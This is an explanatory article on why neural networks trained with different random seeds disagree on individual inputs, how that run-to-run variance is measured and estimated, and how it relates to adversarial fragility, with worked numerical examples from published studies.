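# Prediction variance across training runs and the adversarial fragility of individual inputs

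## What does it mean for a prediction to be unstable?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their output using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure gives the weights random starting values, then adjusts them, one small batch of examples at a time, to reduce the network's error on data with known labels. Because the procedure makes random choices, running it twice produces two different networks. They usually label about the same share of a test set correctly but give different labels to some of its inputs.

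A prediction can also be unstable under small changes to the input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, by an amount a person would hardly notice, so that the same network gives it a different label. Researchers use the word "instability" for both this and disagreement between training runs, and the two may have a common cause. If two networks label an image differently, a slight change to the image might be enough to change either network's label. We can test this claim once we have defined some terms.

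### Logits, probabilities and training runs

For each input the network computes one score per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into predicted probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". The probabilities are about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and the network predicts "cat", the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so if the animal is a cat, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. The same description applies to language models, which at each step assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary.

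A training run is one complete training of a model from a given seed, with the same data, architecture and settings each time. The seed is a number that starts the program's random number generator. If the code passes it to each random step, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the augmentation (random crops, flips and similar alterations of the training images) and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that take both images and text, the code used the seed for the initial weights and dropout but not for shuffling the data, so all three runs in each group used the training examples in the same order.

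Training can vary between runs even when a seed controls every random choice. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, and computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, traces most nondeterminism in training to this effect.

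Software can force a fixed order. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode in PyTorch, a widely used library, swaps in deterministic operations, raises an error where none exists, and guarantees its results only for one release on one platform. DeepSeek's engineers wrote deterministic routines for their whole pipeline and report little loss of speed. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but it takes extra engineering, and most published training runs probably do not have it.

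### One bit is enough

Intuitively, the initial weights should matter most among these sources, since they determine where training starts. Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* by giving each source its own seed. They varied one seed at a time across 100 networks and kept the others constant. The GPU library cuDNN has no seed, so they could only switch its nondeterminism on or off. They switched it off when studying the other sources, which reduced speed by roughly 15%. They trained a 14-layer ResNet, a standard design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network classified 90.0% of the test pictures correctly.

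| What varied between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs | Gain from averaging two models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

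Disagreement is the probability that two independent runs give an input different labels. The last column concerns ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models by averaging or voting. Averaging two identical networks would change nothing, so a gain of 1.8 points means that the two make different mistakes. Disagreement is also lower between ensembles than between single networks. It fell to 6.9% between ensembles of two networks and to 2.0% between ensembles of twenty.

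The rows of the table are nearly identical: rounding noise in a GPU library caused about as much variation as redrawing every initial weight. Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would still produce the full effect. They moved one weight in the first layer to the next number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and changed nothing else. The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and by 10.42 points after three. Both ended up near 90%, but across 100 such runs, each with a different weight altered, two networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures.

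This explains why the sources of randomness have similar effects. Training amplifies any difference in the weights, however small, until the runs diverge. Any source that changes the weights at all therefore gets the full amplification, and adding more sources has little further effect.

The amplification requires a nonlinear network. The one-bit change altered no test predictions for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, but it produced 23.4% disagreement in a network with a single fully connected hidden layer. The one-bit change also does not always cause as much disagreement as varying every source. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, it produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% when every source varied.

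### Does the finding hold up?

Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters most for variation between training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, lists one in which initial weights mattered more than data order, one in which data order mattered more, and one in which fixing the data order had no effect. His replication suggests that the length of training partly explains the disagreement. With 64 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 4,000 runs per setting, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when all sources varied. With a single epoch, varying any one source gave 25–40% less variance than varying all of them.

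Jordan also multiplied one initial weight by 1.001. In 128-epoch trainings, this change alone produced 5.14% disagreement, compared with 5.19% for different seeds. In short trainings the gap was larger, with 7.0–7.5% disagreement compared with about 8.5%. Summers and Dinneen trained their CIFAR-10 networks for at least 50 epochs, which is long enough for the difference to vanish.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how this sensitivity changes over the course of training. They copied a network at different points in training, perturbed one copy, and then trained both with identical batches and deterministic arithmetic. They compared the results using the loss barrier, which is the rise in training loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. Altering one weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same perturbations had much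 less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large ones had any.

This seems to conflict with a result from Summers and Dinneen, who trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing randomness. They found nearly as much variability in accuracy as when the randomness was present from the start. However, they added fresh randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed training only once. The two studies also used different measures, and Kwok and colleagues note that a zero barrier does not guarantee identical labels.

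Pre-trained networks were far more stable in these experiments than randomly initialized ones. This matters because much practical work now consists of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a new task. For some language tasks, however, longer pre-training made fine-tuning less stable.

In language-model pre-training, the sensitivity can persist beyond early training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a small model of 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps, changed its weights by about one part in 100,000 at various points, and continued training both versions on the same batches. After a change at step 2,000 and 1,000 further steps, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token about 27% of the time, compared with 1–1.5% for a change at step 4,000. Two more seeds showed the same contrast at different steps.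 A larger model of 1.5 billion weights showed a similar but much weaker pattern, with disagreement of about 2.3%, so the 27% figure may not hold for large systems.

The claim that every source counts equally holds up less well outside classification. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and scored them by FID, a distance between the statistics of 50,000 generated images and those of real ones. Varying only the random noise in the training loss produced 77% of the full standard deviation between runs, compared with 67% for the initial weights alone and 51% for the data order alone. When they fixed all seeds and left only GPU nondeterminism, the final weights still differed by 5–6% of their size, but the score barely changed. Because FID describes a whole set of images, it could stay the same while individual images change.

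In other settings where researchers vary initial weights and data order, neither tends to matter much more than the other. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two have equal influence on accuracy for data unlike the training data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombines the initial weights of ten seeds with the data orders of the same ten. A seed's original performance had almost no correlation with how well its initial weights did under other data orders (−0.12), or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). Each combination had only one run, so this result is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if small differences grow unpredictably and no starting point is inherently better.

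In long training runs of ordinary image classifiers, it makes little difference which random choice a researcher varies. A researcher measuring how uncertain a prediction is can therefore change the whole seed without identifying the source of the variation. For generators, short training runs and fine-tuning, the source is worth checking.

### Changing the input instead of the run

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, in a way that should not matter to the correct answer, so that a model gives it a wrong label. "Slightly" needs a number. Write the input as a list of numbers $x$, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, and the change as $\delta$. A norm measures the size of $\delta$:

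- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The $L_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
- The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation an attacker may use in a test. The attack distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label $f(x)$:

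$$d(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

A picture with two pixels shows how this works. Let a two-class model have the logit margin $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.3$, and let the picture be $(0.6,\ 0.4)$, so that the margin is 0.5. The label flips once the margin drops below zero. The shortest route in $L_2$ lowers the first pixel by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.08, a distance of 0.1. In $L_\infty$ it is best to move both pixels by the same amount, about 0.071 each. In $L_1$ it is best to spend everything on the more influential pixel and raise it by 0.125. (These moves reach the exact tie, and anything beyond it flips the label.)

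Whether the picture counts as fragile depends on the norm and budget used in the test. A common budget for small colour images is 8/255, or about 0.031, in $L_\infty$, and an attacker can't change this picture's predicted label within it. With a budget of 0.5 in $L_2$, an attacker could change the label easily.

Real images give the attacker far more numbers to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of about 1.7. Many tiny changes that all push the margin in the same direction can add up to a large change in it. For deep networks, we usually can't compute the attack distance exactly. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof that no perturbation up to some size works gives a lower bound.

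### Three things under one name

"Instability" can mean that a model's accuracy varies between training runs. It can also mean that the prediction for a particular input varies between runs. Run-to-run variance measures this as the variance, over independent training runs, of the probability predicted for that input. Finally, it can mean adversarial fragility, where a small change to the input (a small attack distance) is enough to change the label that a single trained model assigns.

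Accuracy can stay steady across training runs while predictions on individual inputs vary widely. Across 60,000 of Jordan's 64-epoch training runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points, but one test picture was labeled correctly in just 36.2% of the runs. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model tested on 200 two-choice questions about everyday physics. The small perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 answers but left accuracy at exactly 56.0%, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

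It is much less obvious whether inputs with high run-to-run variance are also adversarially fragile, with a small attack distance. Run-to-run variance comes from chance differences between networks given the same input, whereas attack distance depends on how a single network responds when an attacker changes the input in the worst direction they can find.

The definitions alone don't determine whether variance between runs predicts fragility. Suppose a second training run produces the margin $1.5x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.4$ for the earlier two-pixel picture. At $(0.6,\ 0.4)$ this is also 0.5, so the two models predict identical probabilities. But the second model's margin falls half as steeply, so its attack distance in $L_2$ is 0.2 instead of 0.1. If run-to-run variance does predict fragility in real networks, it must be because training produces a regular relationship between the size of the margin,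 its steepness and its variation between runs.

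## How is the spread of predictions across training runs measured?

The direct way to measure how much a prediction depends on the seed is to train the model K times, changing only the seed, and compare the results. Every run uses the same stopping rule and the same test set. The researcher runs each trained model on every test input with dropout and augmentation switched off, and saves the class probabilities and, if possible, the logits. The result is a grid with one row per input and one column per run. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, built such a grid from 100 retrainings to study the predicted risk of death after a heart attack.

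Researchers differ on whether to count every run. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, counted only models whose error was at most two percentage points above that of a reference model. A set of models that perform about equally well is called a Rashomon set. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, counted every run, for a reason specific to privacy-protecting training. Counting every run also fits the definition of run-to-run variance, which covers any model the training procedure produces.

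### Spread in the probabilities

Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that run $k$ gives to the correct class of input $x$, and $\bar p(x)$ for the mean over the K runs. The sample variance is

$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(p_k(x) - \bar p(x)\big)^2$$

Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the probability. Suppose five runs give the correct class of input A the probabilities 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, and that of input B 0.85, 0.30, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.75. The means are 0.96 and 0.60, and the standard deviations are 0.016 and 0.22. (Hamman and colleagues divide by K instead of K − 1, which with five runs makes the variance a fifth smaller.)

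The sample variance estimates the true run-to-run variance, which *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) defines as an average over all possible seeds. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the true variance can't exceed 1/4, which it reaches when half the runs predict 0 and half predict 1.

The variance also limits how far apart two runs are likely to be. If the true variance is $\sigma^2$, the difference between two independent runs has variance $2\sigma^2$, so by Chebyshev's inequality they differ by ε or more with probability at most $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. (Here ε is a gap between predictions, not a perturbation budget.) If input A's true variance is 0.00025, two runs differ by 0.1 or more at most 5% of the time. Williams and Schuler call a procedure (ε, δ)-stable on a test set if this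 probability is at most δ for every input in the set. They also derive a condition on the variance that guarantees stability, but it is too strict to help with single models because it can't hold unless δ is above about 0.45.

With more than two classes, the correct class can hold still while the others move. Suppose one run gives three classes the probabilities (0.4, 0.6, 0) and another gives (0.4, 0, 0.6), and the first class is correct. The variance of its probability is zero, yet the two runs predict different labels. Adding up the variances of all the classes fixes this:

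$$V(x) = \sum_{c} s_c^2(x)$$

For these two runs $V$ is 0.36. With two classes, $V$ is simply twice the variance of either one.

Variance doesn't show the shape of the spread or whether the spread changes any decision. A standard deviation of 0.05 is harmless around a mean of 0.9, but around 0.5 it flips the label in about half the runs. Miller and Blume therefore use an interval width, the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a row, which a doctor can read as the range of risks a patient might plausibly receive. But the width is unaffected by a failure that occurs in only 1% of runs, and it can't distinguish an even spread from two clusters at opposite ends. With fewer than about 40 runs, each percentile usually falls between the two most extreme values on its side, so the width is close to the full range.

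A different approach comes from information theory. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The mutual information between the label and the choice of run is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

$$I(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p_k(x)\big)$$

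Here $p_k(x)$ is the full list of class probabilities. The mutual information is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the K predictions. If every run gives two classes 50% each, both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is zero, because the predictions are identical, though each is uncertain. If half the runs give one class 100% and the other half give the other class 100%, the second term is zero and the mutual information is 0.69. The first term, the entropy of the average prediction, is 0.69 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

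Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, show that the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information is proportional to the variance summed over classes. They offer this as a reason why variance, the cruder measure, works well in practice. The approximation is good for input B, where the summed variance is 0.080 (dividing by K) and the mutual information is 0.087, but poor for input A, where the figures are 0.0004 and 0.0027. For two classes, expanding around the mean probability instead gives roughly $\sigma^2 / \big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$, which is close to the mutual information for both inputs. Mutual information is therefore more sensitive than variance to differences between runs when confidence is high.

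### Spread in the labels

When only the final decision matters, it is enough to compare labels. The flip rate is the share of runs whose label differs from the most common one. Disagreement is the share of pairs of runs with different labels:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_k(x) \neq \hat y_l(x)\big]$$

With a threshold of 0.5, input B gets the correct label in three runs and the wrong one in two. The flip rate is 40%, and six of the ten pairs disagree. (Miller and Blume give the name "flip rate" to what is here called disagreement, so published figures need checking before anyone compares them.)

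For two classes, the flip rate determines the disagreement rate. If a share $q$ of all possible runs gives the positive label, two independent runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Kulynych and colleagues point out that this is proportional to the variance of the decision, coded as 0 or 1. They double the scale, to $4q(1-q)$, so that an input scores 1 when half the runs give it each label. With more classes, inputs with the same flip rate can have different disagreement rates. If half the runs give one label and the other half give another, both rates are 50%. If the other half are split evenly among five other labels, the flip rate is still 50% but the disagreement rate rises to 70%.

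Labels change abruptly, and this can mislead in both directions. Two runs at 0.51 and 0.49 count as a full disagreement, while two runs at 0.99 and 0.55 count as perfect agreement. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, asked whether churn, the disagreement averaged over a test set, might come mostly from near-ties. They defined a softer version in which each run's probabilities are first divided by the largest of them:

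$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_c \left| \left(\frac{p_c}{\max p}\right)^{\alpha} - \left(\frac{p'_c}{\max p'}\right)^{\alpha} \right|$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the predictions of two runs, and the result is averaged over the test set. As α grows, the measure approaches ordinary churn. With α = 1, the pair at 0.51 and 0.49 scores only 0.04. Across five runs of a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, churn was 8.0% and the soft measure was 9.2%. The soft measure would have been far lower than churn if near-ties had caused most of the churn, so the probabilities had changed substantially between runs.

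Another measure is ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two models in a set disagree. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) uses it to compare sets of equally good models. It is a poor measure of run-to-run spread because it can only grow as runs are added. An input whose label flips in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of showing a disagreement among ten runs and a 63% chance among a hundred. Neither ambiguity nor the full range of probabilities can therefore be compared between studies that trained different numbers of models.

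| Measure | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the correct class | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Variance | 0.00025 | 0.050 |
| Standard deviation | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| Variance summed over both classes | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval width | 0.038 | 0.525 |
| Mutual information | 0.0027 | 0.087 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 40% |
| Disagreement | 0% | 60% |
| Standard deviation of the logit | 0.45 | 1.02 |

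### Confident predictions look steadier than they are

The last row of the table differs from the others. Input B's standard deviation is 14 times input A's when measured in probability, but only 2.3 times as large when measured in logits.

The reason is the shape of the function that turns logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the correct class is the logistic function of the logit margin $z$:

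$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A small spread in the logit therefore becomes a spread in probability of roughly

$$\mathrm{sd}(p) \approx p(1-p)\,\mathrm{sd}(z)$$

Take two inputs whose logits both have a standard deviation of 1 across runs. If the mean logit is 2, the probability is about 0.88 and its standard deviation is about 0.105. If the mean logit is 6, the probability is about 0.9975 and its standard deviation is about 0.0025. The networks' scores moved just as much in both cases, but the second prediction looks 40 times steadier. (A spread of 1 is wide enough to strain the approximation. For normally distributed logits the true values are closer to 0.12 and 0.005, a ratio of 24.)

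The same effect applies to mutual information, but more weakly. Smith and Gal note that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so it must be low for any input where the average prediction is confident.

The spread in probability is the right measure for someone who acts on a prediction, since they have no reason to care whether the probability is 0.9975 or 0.9933. The spread in logits is a better measure of how much the network's function has changed, but differences of no practical importance can dominate it. For example, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 are 4.6 logits apart. It is best to report both spreads. With more than two classes, the logit figure should be the spread of the logit margin, not of a single raw logit, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

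The choice of measure matters most when a researcher compares run-to-run variance with another property of an input. Many properties vary with confidence, so if one of them correlates with the variance of the probability, part of that correlation may be due to the factor $p(1-p)$.

### How many runs are enough?

A variance computed from a few runs is itself uncertain. For roughly normal values, its relative standard error is

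$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

The relative standard error of the estimated variance is 71% for 5 runs, 47% for 10 and 14% for 100. The relative error of the standard deviation is about half as large.

These errors matter most when researchers rank inputs by variance. If every input in a test set had the same true variance, 10 runs would still give the top 1% of inputs estimates more than 2.4 times the true value, and the bottom 1% less than a quarter of it. This tenfold difference between "stable" and "unstable" inputs would be due entirely to chance. With 100 runs, it would shrink to a factor of about two. A simple safeguard is to select the high-variance inputs using half of the runs and measure their variance on the other half.

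Predicted probabilities are often far from normally distributed across runs, and rare failures are especially easy to miss. Suppose an input gets 0.99 in 95% of runs and 0.20 in the other 5%. About 60% of ten-run experiments would contain no failures, so their measured spread would be zero. Flip rates are also imprecise when estimated from few runs. Jordan's networks labelled one test picture correctly in 36.2% of 60,000 runs. The standard error of that rate is 0.2 percentage points, but with 10 runs it would have been 15 points.

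Measuring many inputs at once requires relatively few extra training runs, since each new model gives a prediction for all of them. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the number of retrainings needed to estimate disagreement grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, about 185 runs are enough to estimate the share of positive labels for one input to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. About 645 are enough to estimate it that precisely for 10,000 inputs at once, with the same confidence. These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer runs are usually enough.

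Estimating the average spread over a whole test set takes far fewer models than estimating it for each input. Two models can give a usable estimate of churn, because the errors on individual inputs partly cancel, but comparing two models reveals almost nothing about which inputs are unstable.

### Dropout as a substitute for retraining

Training a hundred copies of a model often takes too much computing time. Hamman and colleagues report that 40 retrainings on a hospital dataset of about 100,000 rows take more than five days. This is a strong reason to estimate the spread from a single trained model.

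Monte Carlo dropout is the best-known shortcut. The researcher leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time. The variance or mutual information of the outputs is then used in place of the spread over models. Under certain assumptions, this approximates a Bayesian calculation in which the weights are uncertain because the data are limited, which is different from the spread across seeds. Smith and Gal also found that dropout captures the Bayesian uncertainty incompletely, leaving gaps when they mapped it over a space of handwritten digits.

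Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* that ordinary Monte Carlo dropout overstates how much good models differ, because it includes networks ruined by switching off units. Their method keeps the dropout weak enough that the altered networks' loss stays close to the original network's.

The comparison between dropout and retraining used six small tabular datasets of financial and medical data, and networks with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units. Dropout produced models 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining. At the same permitted loss, dropout mostly gave a higher spread of predictions than retraining. On two of the datasets, dropout showed plenty of spread where retraining showed almost none.

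Hsu and colleagues count a larger spread from dropout as a success, which is reasonable for their purpose. They want to know how far apart the predictions of equally good models could be, and any finite search can only underestimate that. Run-to-run variance, however, is the spread that retraining actually produces, so dropout fails as a substitute if it finds a large spread where retraining finds almost none.

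Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that on larger networks, dropout may instead find less spread than retraining does, because it may reach only models close to the trained one. They suggest training a few models and applying dropout to each. Their results also support this for another reason. When they applied the same dropout to five networks that differed only in their initial weights, the estimates of spread differed between networks. Run-to-run variance is a property of the training procedure and has a single value for each input, so an estimate from one network partly reflects that network's initial weights.

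### Changing the weights slightly

Another shortcut is to add a small random change to the weights of a trained model and see how far its output moves. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, calls the result test prediction variance. If the change $\delta w$ is small, the output shifts by about $J(x)\,\delta w$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. For one input the variance is therefore about

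$$J(x)\, C\, J(x)^{\top}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the weight changes. Arpit averages this over inputs, which gives the compact form $\mathrm{Tr}(H_{\mathrm{eff}}\,C)$, with $H_{\mathrm{eff}}$ the average of $J^{\top}J$.

For example, the two-pixel classifier with the margin $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.3$ has a margin of 0.5 at the picture (0.6, 0.4). The derivatives of the margin with respect to its three weights, counting the constant as one, are 0.6, 0.4 and 1. If each weight receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the margin is 0.01 × (0.36 + 0.16 + 1) = 0.0152, and its standard deviation is about 0.12. The margin is about four standard deviations above zero, so noise of this size would almost never flip the label.

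Arpit states explicitly that this is a local quantity, different from the variance over retraining. The two coincide in one case, linear regression on noisy labels, where the refits differ in their labels, not their seeds. For deep networks, there is good reason to expect the two quantities to differ. Training amplified Summers and Dinneen's one-bit change, but it doesn't amplify noise added afterwards. The noise therefore shows only how predictions vary near one solution, while training with another seed can reach a solution far from it.

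In Arpit's experiments, across 324 synthetic set-ups, the measure's value on training inputs closely matched its value on test inputs, except when there were very few training examples. Among models with low training loss, the measure also tended to rise with test loss. It remains untested whether the measure would rank individual inputs in the same order as retraining would.

### Sampling the neighbourhood of an input

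Hamman and colleagues leave the weights alone and vary the input. They studied language models fine-tuned to classify rows of a table, such as credit applications written out as sentences. A language model first converts its text into lists of numbers called embeddings. They add small random noise to the embedding of an input to get $k$ neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and compute what they call local stability:

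$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|f(x) - f(x_i)\big|$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. The score is high if the model is confident throughout the neighbourhood and its predictions hardly vary there. Suppose $f(x)$ is 0.90 and five neighbours get 0.92, 0.88, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.70, their average distance from 0.90 is 0.21, and $S$ is 0.49. If all five had stayed within 0.01 of 0.90, $S$ would have been close to 0.9. The noise is random, so a high score doesn't rule out that an attacker could find a bad direction.

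Of these substitutes, this one has been tested most directly against retraining. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned T0, a language model from 2021, 40 times on each of six datasets, using 128 training examples. They then checked how well scores from a single model ranked the test inputs by their variance across the 40 models. Rank correlations are given without their signs because a high score should go with low variance, so a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

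| Dataset | Predicted probability | Dropout | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| German | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Bank | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Car | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Local stability was best or tied for best every time, though the plain predicted probability did about as well on two datasets. Hamman and colleagues used the average of the dropout predictions rather than their variance, so the dropout column does not quite test Monte Carlo dropout as described above.

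In a larger comparison on the Adult data with 100 fine-tuned models, the correlation with prediction variance was 0.80 for local stability, 0.70 for dropout, 0.55 for a method that searches for harmful changes to the weights, and 0.39 for the predicted probability. Retraining and evaluating the 100 models took about 550 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for local stability, including training its one model.

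The theory behind the score is weaker than these results. Under assumptions about how fine-tuned models differ, Hamman and colleagues prove that the average prediction over such models is at least $S - \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon^2/32}$. They used k = 30 neighbours, which at ε = 0.2 guarantees the bound with a probability of only about 4%. Reaching 95% would take about 2,400 neighbours. The theorem also requires ε to exceed a quantity that nobody can compute from one model, and nothing follows from a low score. The case for local stability therefore rests on the measured correlations, which come from models fine-tuned on small datasets and may not hold for networks trained from random weights.

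It is also unclear how much of the correlation comes from the neighbourhood's variability and how much from its average confidence. When Hamman and colleagues used only the variability, the correlations were consistently weaker. Confidence would predict the variance of a probability to some extent even if every input's logit varied equally between runs, because a small change in the logit changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. Their comparisons use only labels and probabilities, so they can't separate this effect from real differences in how much the logits vary.

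## Do networks with the same accuracy agree on individual inputs?

Networks with the same accuracy usually disagree on many individual inputs, often about as many as each network gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's networks mislabelled 10.0% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and two of them disagreed on 10.7%. Jordan's 2023 study gives the most detailed account of how accuracy can stay steady while so many predictions change.

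Jordan trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for four different lengths of time, with 60,000 runs per length that differed only in their seed.

| Training length (epochs) | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The networks in the first row had untrained, random weights, so they scored around 10%, as guessing would. After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy was 94.42%. A few seeds produced networks above 95%, with over a tenth fewer errors than average. It would be natural to keep one of those networks and discard the rest.

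Jordan tested whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks by splitting the 10,000 test pictures into two halves and comparing each network's scores on them. After 4 epochs, networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 epochs this relationship had almost disappeared. The best quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Choosing a seed by its test score would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new pictures.

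### Errors that behave like coin flips

The lucky seeds make sense if each network's errors are close to independent coin flips, with a different bias for each picture. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that err on input $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if a particular run errs on it and 0 otherwise. The variance of the error rate on $n$ test inputs is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)\right]$$

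The covariances measure whether a run that errs on one input is more likely than usual to err on another. If errors are independent, the covariances are zero and only the first sum remains:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-epoch networks this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

Only 36.2% of the runs correctly labelled the test picture mentioned earlier, and 60.7% correctly labelled another. If errors on the two pictures are independent, a run should get both right 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the time. The actual figure was 21.83%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test pictures, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points, and Jordan notes that the pictures in these pairs look alike.

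We can also estimate from these figures how many errors change between runs. A standard deviation of 0.145 points implies that $\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is about 210. The probability that exactly one of two independent runs gets picture $i$ right is $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so we should expect this to happen on about 420 of the 10,000 pictures. An average run makes 558 errors, and a second run gets about 210 of those pictures right and about 210 others wrong.

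These changes mostly cancel in the total. If each of 420 pictures is equally likely to favour either run, the difference in the number of correct pictures has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{420} \approx 20$, or 0.2 percentage points. Because accuracy is a sum over many inputs, it would stay steady even if the predictions on every input were very unstable.

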